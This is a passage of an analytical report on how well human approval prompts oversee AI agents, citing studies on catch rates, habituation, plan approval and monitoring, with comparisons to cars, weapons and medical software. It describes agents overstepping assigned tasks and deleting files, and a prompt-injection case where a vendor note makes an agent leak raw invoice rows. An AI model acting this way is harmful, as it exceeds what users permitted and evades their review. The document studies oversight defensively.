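Suppose a programmer answers 200 permission prompts a day, and one command in every 1,000 is dangerous. The rate of dangerous commands is a guess, but 200 prompts a day is plausible for a heavy user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each instruction to Claude Code set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, and that a typical session had about four exchanges. Five such sessions would produce about 200 actions, although some would be reads that need no prompt.

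On these assumptions, the programmer sees 0.2 dangerous commands a day, or one every five working days. If she catches 13.6% of them, she approves the other 86.4%, which is 0.2 × 0.864 = 0.173 a day, or about one every six working days.

| Reviewer | Share of dangerous commands caught | One gets through about every |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 5 working days |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 5.3 working days |
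| All testers | 13.6% | 5.8 working days |
| Testers early in a session | about 17% | 6 working days |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases | 83% | 29 working days |
| Auto mode, August experiment | 89% | 45 working days |

Her 200 decisions a day therefore delay the next mistake by less than one working day. She would have to catch about 98% of dangerous commands to approve only one in a year of 230 working days.

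If only one command in 10,000 were dangerous, all the intervals would be ten times as long, but auto mode would still let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. With one dangerous command in 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would also block four or five safe commands for each dangerous one it caught. This usually disrupts the work only slightly, because Claude typically finds another way to do it.

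### What users approve, reject and stop seeing

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. The earlier post put the rate at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that people aren't looking, because an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were safe. But the testers in the experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which makes the high approval rate more worrying.

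People treat plans differently from command prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Plans appear less often than command prompts, are easier to read, and concern choices that users care about. Anthropic's analysis of sessions found that people make about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. A user who reviews a single command is therefore checking a decision that she has mostly left to the agent. Some users who reject a plan may simply prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans.

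Many users had arranged to see fewer prompts well before auto mode became the default. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

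Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The sample also leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

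Experienced users review fewer actions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the point where Claude stops.

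Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither figure measures how often people stopped something dangerous.

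The study also found less human involvement in harder work among Anthropic's other customers. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

Anthropic concluded that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its data clearly show that people move away from such approval when they can, but not that the monitoring they do instead catches more mistakes.

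### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, and it happens without a decision to stop paying attention. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and continued to fall after that. The decline was slower when the warnings changed in appearance. Permission prompts usually look alike, and most can be approved without harm, so they are well suited to producing habituation.

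Reviewers may also miss dangerous commands because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading commands is a different task, and the same effect may not apply. If it does, programmers could do worse than Anthropic's testers, because dangerous commands are probably rarer in ordinary work than in Anthropic's test.

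Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can produce two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. The traveller might not notice that her new flight leaves from a different airport because the flight assistant did not mention it. In an error of commission, she follows a wrong recommendation despite having information that contradicts it, such as a calendar entry showing that she will be in a meeting when the flight leaves. In their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

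A design change that reduces habituation may not reduce automation bias. Changing the look of a prompt may make the traveller read it, but she may still accept the proposed action because she trusts the assistant.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a recent trial, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured this kind of trust by asking 50 professional analysts to study a data set with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible answers, one of which the agent was randomly assigned to favour. The analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Most later remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. But when they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

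The trial shows that the agent can largely determine a decision that a person has considered and believes is her own. Neither answer was wrong, so the trial does not show that the analysts made mistakes. But the agent may also have shaped the plans that users accept, which is a reason not to read too much into the 39% that they reject.

Programmers recognise some of these habits in themselves. In the interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 respondents answered questions about permission requests, and could select more than one answer:

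- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Interviewees gave practical reasons for not reviewing every action carefully. One said there were too many requests to go through them all, and another found careful review exhausting. A third said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A fourth said that under a three-hour deadline they would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

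In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. If that is accurate, people may review the most important requests better than their overall approval rate suggests. But 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is difficult to reconcile with the 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers. The two groups differ, and the survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, but people's reports of their own attention are still weak evidence of how well they review.

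### Seven oversteps in a simulated day

The traveller gets only a few prompts, about everyday matters such as payments and emails, unlike a programmer who sees 200 a day. Yan tested a situation closer to hers in August 2026, when 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and the day's tasks required 11 of them. The other 7, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

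Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, the participant approved or refused every action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions, allowed some and sent the rest to the participant. In the third, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of Yan's four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Average prompts per person | Oversteps blocked | Oversteps approved when a prompt appeared |
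|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules protected people least because most of them only postponed the decision about whether to allow an action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the assistant had to request approval before acting, and they usually gave it. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead under this design, participants had approved 133. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

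Every action in the private information category was an overstep, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any required work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". Before the day began, participants had also said "never" to some actions that later came up under an "ask" rule. They approved 24 of the 56 such oversteps that appeared as prompts.

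In the automated design, the model sent all 7 oversteps to the participants, but they approved 46% of them. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably stricter. However, the study took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to set in, so a longer test might show a benefit from fewer prompts.

People blocked oversteps in Yan's study far more often than they blocked dangerous commands in Anthropic's, but the two rates measure different things. In Yan's study, an overstep was any action outside the assigned task, and some were arguably helpful. When every action required approval, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, while only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of those approvals may have been careful decisions to accept useful help, whereas few people would knowingly accept the dangerous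 commands in Anthropic's experiment.

The study also had no real money or private data at stake. Yan added participants to the rules group after the first round of recruitment, though the original sample gave a similar result. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group still did significantly worse than the group that approved every action, but not significantly worse than the group with automated review. Participants reported feeling similarly high control under all three designs, so a product can make people feel in charge without protecting them better.

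### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The people in these studies mostly set their own pace, but an employer can build hurried approval into the job. In a ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described such a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it. If they did not match, the software flagged the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signed off on the refusal.

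Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Doctors could sign refusals in batches, so the average does not show that they looked at each claim even that long. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to process 50 claims.

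Cigna disputed the account. It said the software was a simple way to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests and did not use AI. It also said the checks took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. However, patients could still be left with the bill.

In response to the report, leaders of a US House committee asked Cigna in May 2023 for information about the process, and customers in California filed a proposed class action that July. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the lawsuit to continue. A 2024 California law on insurers' use of AI and other software requires a qualified health professional to decide medical necessity after considering the patient's history and circumstances, but it does not set a minimum time for each case.

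Each refusal by Cigna's software needed a doctor's approval before it took effect, just as an agent's tool call can need a user's approval, though the software was not an AI agent in the usual sense. The doctors were qualified to judge the claims, whereas some users of coding agents are not qualified to judge the agents' actions. Neither the approval requirement nor the doctors' expertise ensured a real review, because the process let them approve refusals without opening the patients' files.

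## What does approval of single steps miss in a chain of actions?

A person can read every permission prompt carefully and still approve something harmful, because the harm may not appear in any prompt. One approved command can have effects its prompt doesn't show, and a series of permitted actions can lead to a result the user had forbidden.

### Commands that hide their effects

The command "python3 setup.py" runs the code in a file called setup.py, which often installs a project. A prompt showing that command looks routine, but the file can contain any code, and a person who approves the command approves all of it, even if it deletes files.

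The example comes from Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of the damage coding agents do to files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without prompts.) They collected 290 public reports dated between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them fault reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 290 reports, 158 described actual harm, and the rest covered demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

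Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions had run under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both). Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software to 218, so better prompts would have prevented only some of the damage. The reports are public complaints and warnings, so they illustrate how things go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

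An approval prompt can mislead by making a simple action look complicated or a harmful one look simple. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. Now suppose an agent runs "cargo build", which compiles a program written in the Rust language, and one of the outside packages the program relies on is malicious. The prompt shows only "cargo build", but during the build the package reads a secret key that gives access to the user's other computers and changes her command-line settings.

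The agent may not notice either. In 68% of the cases where the reports made its reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Of the losses where the reports made the chances of recovery clear, 40% were at least partly permanent.

Zhong and colleagues propose reviewing effects instead of commands. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes in a holding area and leaves the real files unchanged until the user has seen a list of the changes and accepted them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the unwanted changes were still in the holding area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

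*When Should Users Check?* (2025) calls review at the end the dominant approach in current agentic systems, but by then an ordinary agent has already acted. YoloFS avoids this problem for changes to files, but it doesn't hold back payments or emails. It also can't take back a secret that a program has already read, so it asks before sensitive reads.

### How design sets the number of steps

A rule that requires approval of each action assumes that people can count actions. The count depends heavily on how a developer builds the software.

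Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. The model can request each lookup separately, which takes 20 rounds of the agent loop, or it can write one script that does all 20. Both methods read the same records. The script still pauses at each call and sends it to the developer's application, where the developer can require approval. But the script reports an error if an answer takes longer than about four minutes, so a slow reviewer would disrupt it. Anthropic considers the method a poor fit for tools that need immediate user feedback between calls.

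The difference matters more if the script makes 20 payments instead of 20 lookups.

| Where the software asks for approval | Approvals for the same 20 payments |
|---|---|
| Before each payment the model requests | 20 |
| Before each payment a script makes | 20 |
| Once, before the script starts | 1 |
| Once, before a tool that pays everyone on a list | 1 |
| Nowhere, because an allow rule covers the payment tool | 0 |

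The 20 people receive the same money in every row. In every row but the last, the provider can say that a person approved every action, because the provider decides what counts as an action.

A person can sometimes judge a chain of actions better with fewer approvals. The provider of the flight assistant could combine the cancellation, the payment, the email and the calendar entry into one "rebook trip" tool, so that the traveller sees one prompt instead of 4. If that prompt shows the refund, the new fare and the message to the hotel together, she can judge the rebooking better, and she doesn't have to approve the cancellation before she sees the new flight. If it shows only the question "Rebook trip?", she knows much less than she did with 4 prompts.

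Products differ in how much a single approval covers. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, it asked for approval of every action that needed a permission, and they found no way to approve any in advance. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, one approval could let the agent make any number of deletions in a folder for the rest of the session. They found no way to withdraw that permission within the app, and it was still active when they reopened an old session.

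Allow rules make the count even less meaningful, because a rule that looks narrow can permit any command. Anthropic gives the example of "devbox run *", where the asterisk stands for any text. The rule names one development program, but that program runs whatever command follows "run", including one that deletes files.

If a programmer approves a combined command and chooses not to be asked again, that single click can save up to five permission rules in Claude Code, one for each part that needed approval. The rules also apply to later sessions in the same project. Users can delete them by hand, but Wang, Li and Tian (2026) warn in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that "always allow" clicks keep widening an agent's permissions and that products have no principled way of narrowing them again.

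An agent can also hand work to other agents. When Claude Code delegates a task, the user sees one line with the subagent's name and a short description. The subagent may then make many tool calls, some of which can start further subagents. Anthropic says built-in subagents inherit the main conversation's permission rules, so a rule the user wrote for one job can apply to several agents at once. By default, subagents run in the background, and the main conversation receives only a summary of their work. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, limits background subagents to tools the user has already approved. Its foreground subagents ask for approval as the main agent does.

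### Local and cumulative violations

Even if everyone agreed on what a step was, and every prompt described its step accurately, approval of single steps would still miss some violations. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, explain why with an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The work then goes as follows:

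1. The agent reads the invoices and a note from a vendor, in which an attacker has hidden instructions.
2. Following those instructions, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The file contains the rows the user said not to send, but the request looks fine. The agent is allowed to send files, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary.

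Hossain and colleagues call a violation *local* if the proposed action and its details are enough to reveal it, as when an agent asks to send a file to a prohibited recipient, and *cumulative* if a reviewer can see it only by relating the action to earlier ones. In the auditor example, refusing an earlier step would not have been an obvious solution, because the user restricted what the auditor could receive, not what the agent could copy into a file.

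A check on the current action alone cannot reliably catch this kind of violation, however careful the reviewer is. Suppose the agent does the job twice, and report.csv contains only totals the first time but the raw rows the second. Both times, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only the request can't tell the two cases apart, so she has to give the same answer to both. Approving allows the leak, while refusing also blocks the job she asked for. A program that sees only the request has the same problem.

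Opening the attachment would help in this case, because raw rows look different from totals. It would help less if the agent had written a few sentences based on a confidential document, because a reader can't always tell where the information in a text came from.

Even without an attacker, actions that each look acceptable can together break a user's limit. Suppose the traveller tells her assistant to spend no more than $600 on the whole rebooking. It asks to pay $450 for the flight, then $60 for a bag, $40 for a seat and $80 to change the hotel booking. Every payment is well below $600, but the last one brings the total to $630. If each prompt shows only its own amount, she has to keep the running total herself.

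Software can keep such records for her. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files went into each new file, so it can trace report.csv back to the invoice rows. It also needs information about how the agent made the file, because legitimate totals come from the same rows. In a test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its record of earlier steps.

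In another test, the monitor could block actions by two small AI models. It reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 110 to 13, out of 240 that contained an attack. Completed legitimate jobs fell only slightly, from 214 to 206 of 240. These results depend on a nearly complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every uncertain action cut the share of legitimate jobs completed to 76.7%.

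### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether people could catch these violations with better information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them evenly among four displays. Each person approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, and these included both local and cumulative violations.

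The first display was an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of earlier events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but grouped the relevant ones for the reviewer. In the invoice case, it quoted the restriction and showed the pending email, along with the fact that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It left the reviewer to decide whether sending the file broke the restriction.

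| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better displays reduced approvals of unsafe actions much more than approvals of harmless actions, so people were not just refusing more of everything. Most of the improvement came from giving them the information at all. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the ordinary prompt and the full log.

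The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and participants, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The display may therefore have had no effect on unsafe approvals, or may have slightly increased them. Decisions were about five seconds faster, though the interval for that difference barely excludes zero.

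The consequence display also made no difference to how often people approved violations that depended on a connection across several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the stated consequence. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain that runs through several files, and that a diagram of how each file was made might work better, but they have not tested this.

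People using the best display in this experiment approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though the conditions were favourable. Half of the requests were unsafe. Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work, so people would probably do worse there. The consequences stated in the experiment were also correct. A monitor that missed a connection could give a false reassurance, and reviewers might trust it too readily.

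### The time it takes

The log reduced unsafe approvals considerably, but reading it took more than twice as long as reading an ordinary prompt. For a programmer who answers 200 prompts a day, the median times in the experiment give these totals:

- ordinary prompt: 200 × 16.3 seconds = 3,260 seconds, or about 54 minutes
- full log: 200 × 38.6 seconds = 7,720 seconds, or about 2 hours 9 minutes
- stated consequence: 200 × 33.2 seconds = 6,640 seconds, or about 1 hour 51 minutes

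With the log, she would spend more than a quarter of an eight-hour day on approvals. She could lose more time than that, because a median doesn't reflect the few decisions that take much longer and the prompts interrupt her other work. Wang and colleagues note that one request, to restructure a program's login code, can set off dozens of prompts. She could also lose less time, since she would get faster with practice and many commands need less thought than the scenarios in the experiment.

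Few people would accept two hours of this a day, and anyone who tried would probably start skimming. The traveller's 4 approvals would take about two and a half minutes in total with the full log. A programmer could likewise read the history only when an action sends, publishes or permanently deletes something. If that happened 20 times a day, she would need about 13 minutes. She would not have to approve the earlier steps one by one, as long as the log recorded them. In the invoice example, copying the rows does no harm until the agent tries to send the file.

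### Approving the whole plan

Plan approval, which both xAI's *Plan Mode* and Claude Code offer, seems a natural remedy because it shows the steps together before any of them happens. The traveller would see that her assistant planned to cancel the old booking before buying the new ticket, and could reverse the order. She might also notice that the costs added up to $630. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so people seem to take plans more seriously.

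But a plan can only include what the agent knows when writing it. In the invoice example, the plan would be something like "read the invoices, calculate the totals, send them to the auditor", and the user would be right to approve it. The agent reads the attacker's note only after that. The violation happens when the agent then departs from the plan, and the user never sees that departure.

Agents often depart from their plans, even without an attacker. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight (downloadable) models on web tasks, software repairs and simulated household tasks. Each model wrote a plan and then worked with it in its prompt, but no software enforced it. Between 12% and 68% of runs completed the planned steps in order, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The models followed long plans least often,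 and none kept to plans of more than ten steps in more than a third of runs on any set of tasks.

These figures are not rates of harm, because a change of order may be harmless, or even sensible if the agent learns something new. Stronger models may also follow their plans more closely. But the measure was lenient in one respect, since an agent could take unplanned actions between the planned steps and still count as having followed the plan.

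*From Plan to Action* (2026) found that coding agents departed from their plans less often when the software periodically repeated the plan in the model's prompt. But a reminder is only an instruction and can't block an action. Oota and colleagues also tried software that controlled the order of the work. The share of tasks completed rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs, so enforcing a plan's structure doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

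An AI assistant can also get details wrong when it carries out a correct plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The plan received the top quality rating in 717 cases, but 235 of them, about a third, still ended in the wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the assistant chose the right kind of action but filled in at least one detail incorrectly.

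In one of the tasks, the plan correctly told the assistant to select a suitable itinerary, but the assistant usually selected an unsuitable one. The result was correct 6% of the time when the assistant carried out the plan by itself, and 23% of the time when people could supervise each step. The model was GPT-3.5, which is old, so current assistants should make far fewer of these mistakes. But a traveller who approves the step "book a suitable flight" still hasn't approved a particular flight.

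People were not especially good at judging the plans either, and many trusted flawed ones that looked plausible. When He and colleagues let participants edit the plans, the edits improved one with a serious flaw but made the good ones slightly worse, and average quality fell.

Plan approval works best in addition to later checks, but products can also use it to replace them. When a Claude Code user approves a plan, she also chooses how the program will handle the actions that follow. According to Anthropic, the first option normally starts the work in auto mode, and the second lets her approve each edit. If she started the session with the option to bypass permissions, the first choice turns off further prompts for the whole session.

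A stronger design would have the software enforce parts of the approved plan as limits, such as the recipients, the data they may receive and the total cost. The software would ask again before taking any action outside those limits. For the traveller, a $600 limit on the total cost would hold the $80 hotel fee for her approval after the first three payments, even though she had approved the plan and the fee looks small on its own.

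## How has the same line worked for cars, weapons, medical software and hiring tools?

Regulators of cars, weapons, medical software and hiring tools already make some duties depend on whether a person supervises the machine. The line has been clearest where it depends on a product's design, and weakest where companies describe their own supervision and nobody checks what they say. None of the four rules requires a person to approve every action. A driver has to watch the road, a weapon's operator has to select the target, a clinician has to be able to check the reasons for a recommendation, and an employer has to give a score no more weight than other evidence.

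### Cars: who watches the road

SAE International, an engineers' association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its J3016 standard. US regulators use the 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022) reads, "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the person only has to be ready to take over when prompted. A plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, explains that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving, even if the car is steering.

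Level 2 supervision is much looser than per-action review. The car brakes and steers without the driver approving each action, and the driver steps in if something goes wrong. An AI assistant that worked this way would be an agent under the human-review test, although J3016 treats the person in a Level 2 car as the driver.

Like the user-role levels for AI agents, J3016 levels describe what a system is designed to do, so a Level 2 car is still Level 2 when its driver is asleep.

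In the United States, the level affects which crashes companies must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, manufacturers and operators served with the order must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

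| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Less damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly report |

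Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA explained the difference between the columns in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the scheme. Systems at Level 3 and above do the whole driving task without the driver's involvement, so the agency wants reports of their minor crashes too. One commenter asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 altogether, but it refused because reports on Level 2 cars had already informed many investigations. The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

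Companies test self-driving prototypes with a safety operator at the wheel, and could argue that the operator's supervision makes the car Level 2. The order rules out this argument by treating a system as automated "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", and by treating a prototype as automated if the finished version is meant to drive itself.

A safety operator can be in the car without paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone.

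Ordinary drivers of Level 2 cars also lose concentration. In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which misuse by the driver apparently played a part. In many of the crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to react. The investigation shows that drivers don't always supervise the car even when they are required to, but not how attentive they usually are, because it leaves out trips that ended safely.

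Carmakers can monitor a driver's attention directly, for example with an eye-tracking camera, which permission prompts usually don't do for their users, but many carmakers do it badly. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated driving systems, including how well they monitored drivers. It rated 11 poor and only one acceptable.

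The crash reports provide little evidence about whether the line between Level 2 and Level 3 is in the right place. Companies report crashes without the number of miles driven, and they report different kinds of crash for the two levels. NHTSA describes the reporting order as an early warning of possible defects, and it is better suited to that than to comparing the levels' safety.

### Weapons: who selects the target

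The US military's current policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the definition of an autonomous weapon has not changed since the directive's first version in 2012.

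If a soldier picks out a tank on a screen and fires a homing missile at it, the directive classifies the missile as semi-autonomous because she selected the target, even though the missile steers itself. A drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank it recognises is autonomous. The directive thus classifies a weapon by who selects the target, regardless of who makes the many smaller decisions, such as each turn the missile makes.

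Under the directive, a drone that selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, not a semi-autonomous one. A Level 2 driver does much the same job as that operator, but SAE's scale counts her as driving.

The label matters because an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this review "incredibly rigorous" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision. It also explained that, contrary to common belief, the policy did not ban autonomous weapons, require a "human in the loop" or use that phrase. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander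 can exercise when deciding where and when to use a weapon, without approving each shot.

Some autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons. It also exempts from the review certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. This exemption applies only if the systems target objects, such as incoming missiles, and not people.

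The 2023 revision mostly made the procedure clearer. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but set no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch wanted the Pentagon to be open about its reviews and to grant few waivers. It also pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

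Without public reviews, outsiders can't tell how often the process has stopped or changed a weapon. They also can't tell how carefully operators select targets. Software may find the targets, rank them and suggest when to fire, and the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator makes the selection. If the operator always accepts the first target on the list, the software arguably plays the "determining role" that a credit score played in the SCHUFA case. The directive uses training, testing and clear controls to help operators understand the weapon, but it sets no minimum time or standard of evidence for selecting a target.

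The policy may soon change. A further update was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The article argues for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably. Congress has also been working on rules. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported a committee's approval in July, an early step towards a law.

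The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in autumn 2026. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Medical software: who can check the reasons

A hospital program might read a patient's kidney test and suggest a lower dose of a drug. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software of this kind, known as clinical decision support, from the legal definition of a medical device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, gives two of the conditions for this exclusion. The software must support a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and it must be intended to let her "independently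 review the basis" for its recommendations so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

This condition requires the program to give the reasons for its recommendation, which a permission prompt often leaves out. If the program displayed only "reduce dose to 5 mg" and an approve button, the doctor could refuse, but she couldn't check the advice. To qualify for the exemption, the program would need to show her something like the test result, the dosing rule it applied and the rule's source.

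The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a device unless it meets all the conditions. Developers make the first judgment about whether their product meets them.

The FDA revised its advice on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and again on 29 January, when it issued the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In 2022, the agency had excluded software for urgent decisions, arguing that it went beyond supporting a professional's judgment. The 2026 guidance drops that argument, and some readers concluded that such software could now be exempt.

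Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's analysis, explains why they were wrong. The agency moved the restriction to the condition on independent review. It now holds that a professional who must act urgently can't independently review the basis for a recommendation. In one of its examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device.

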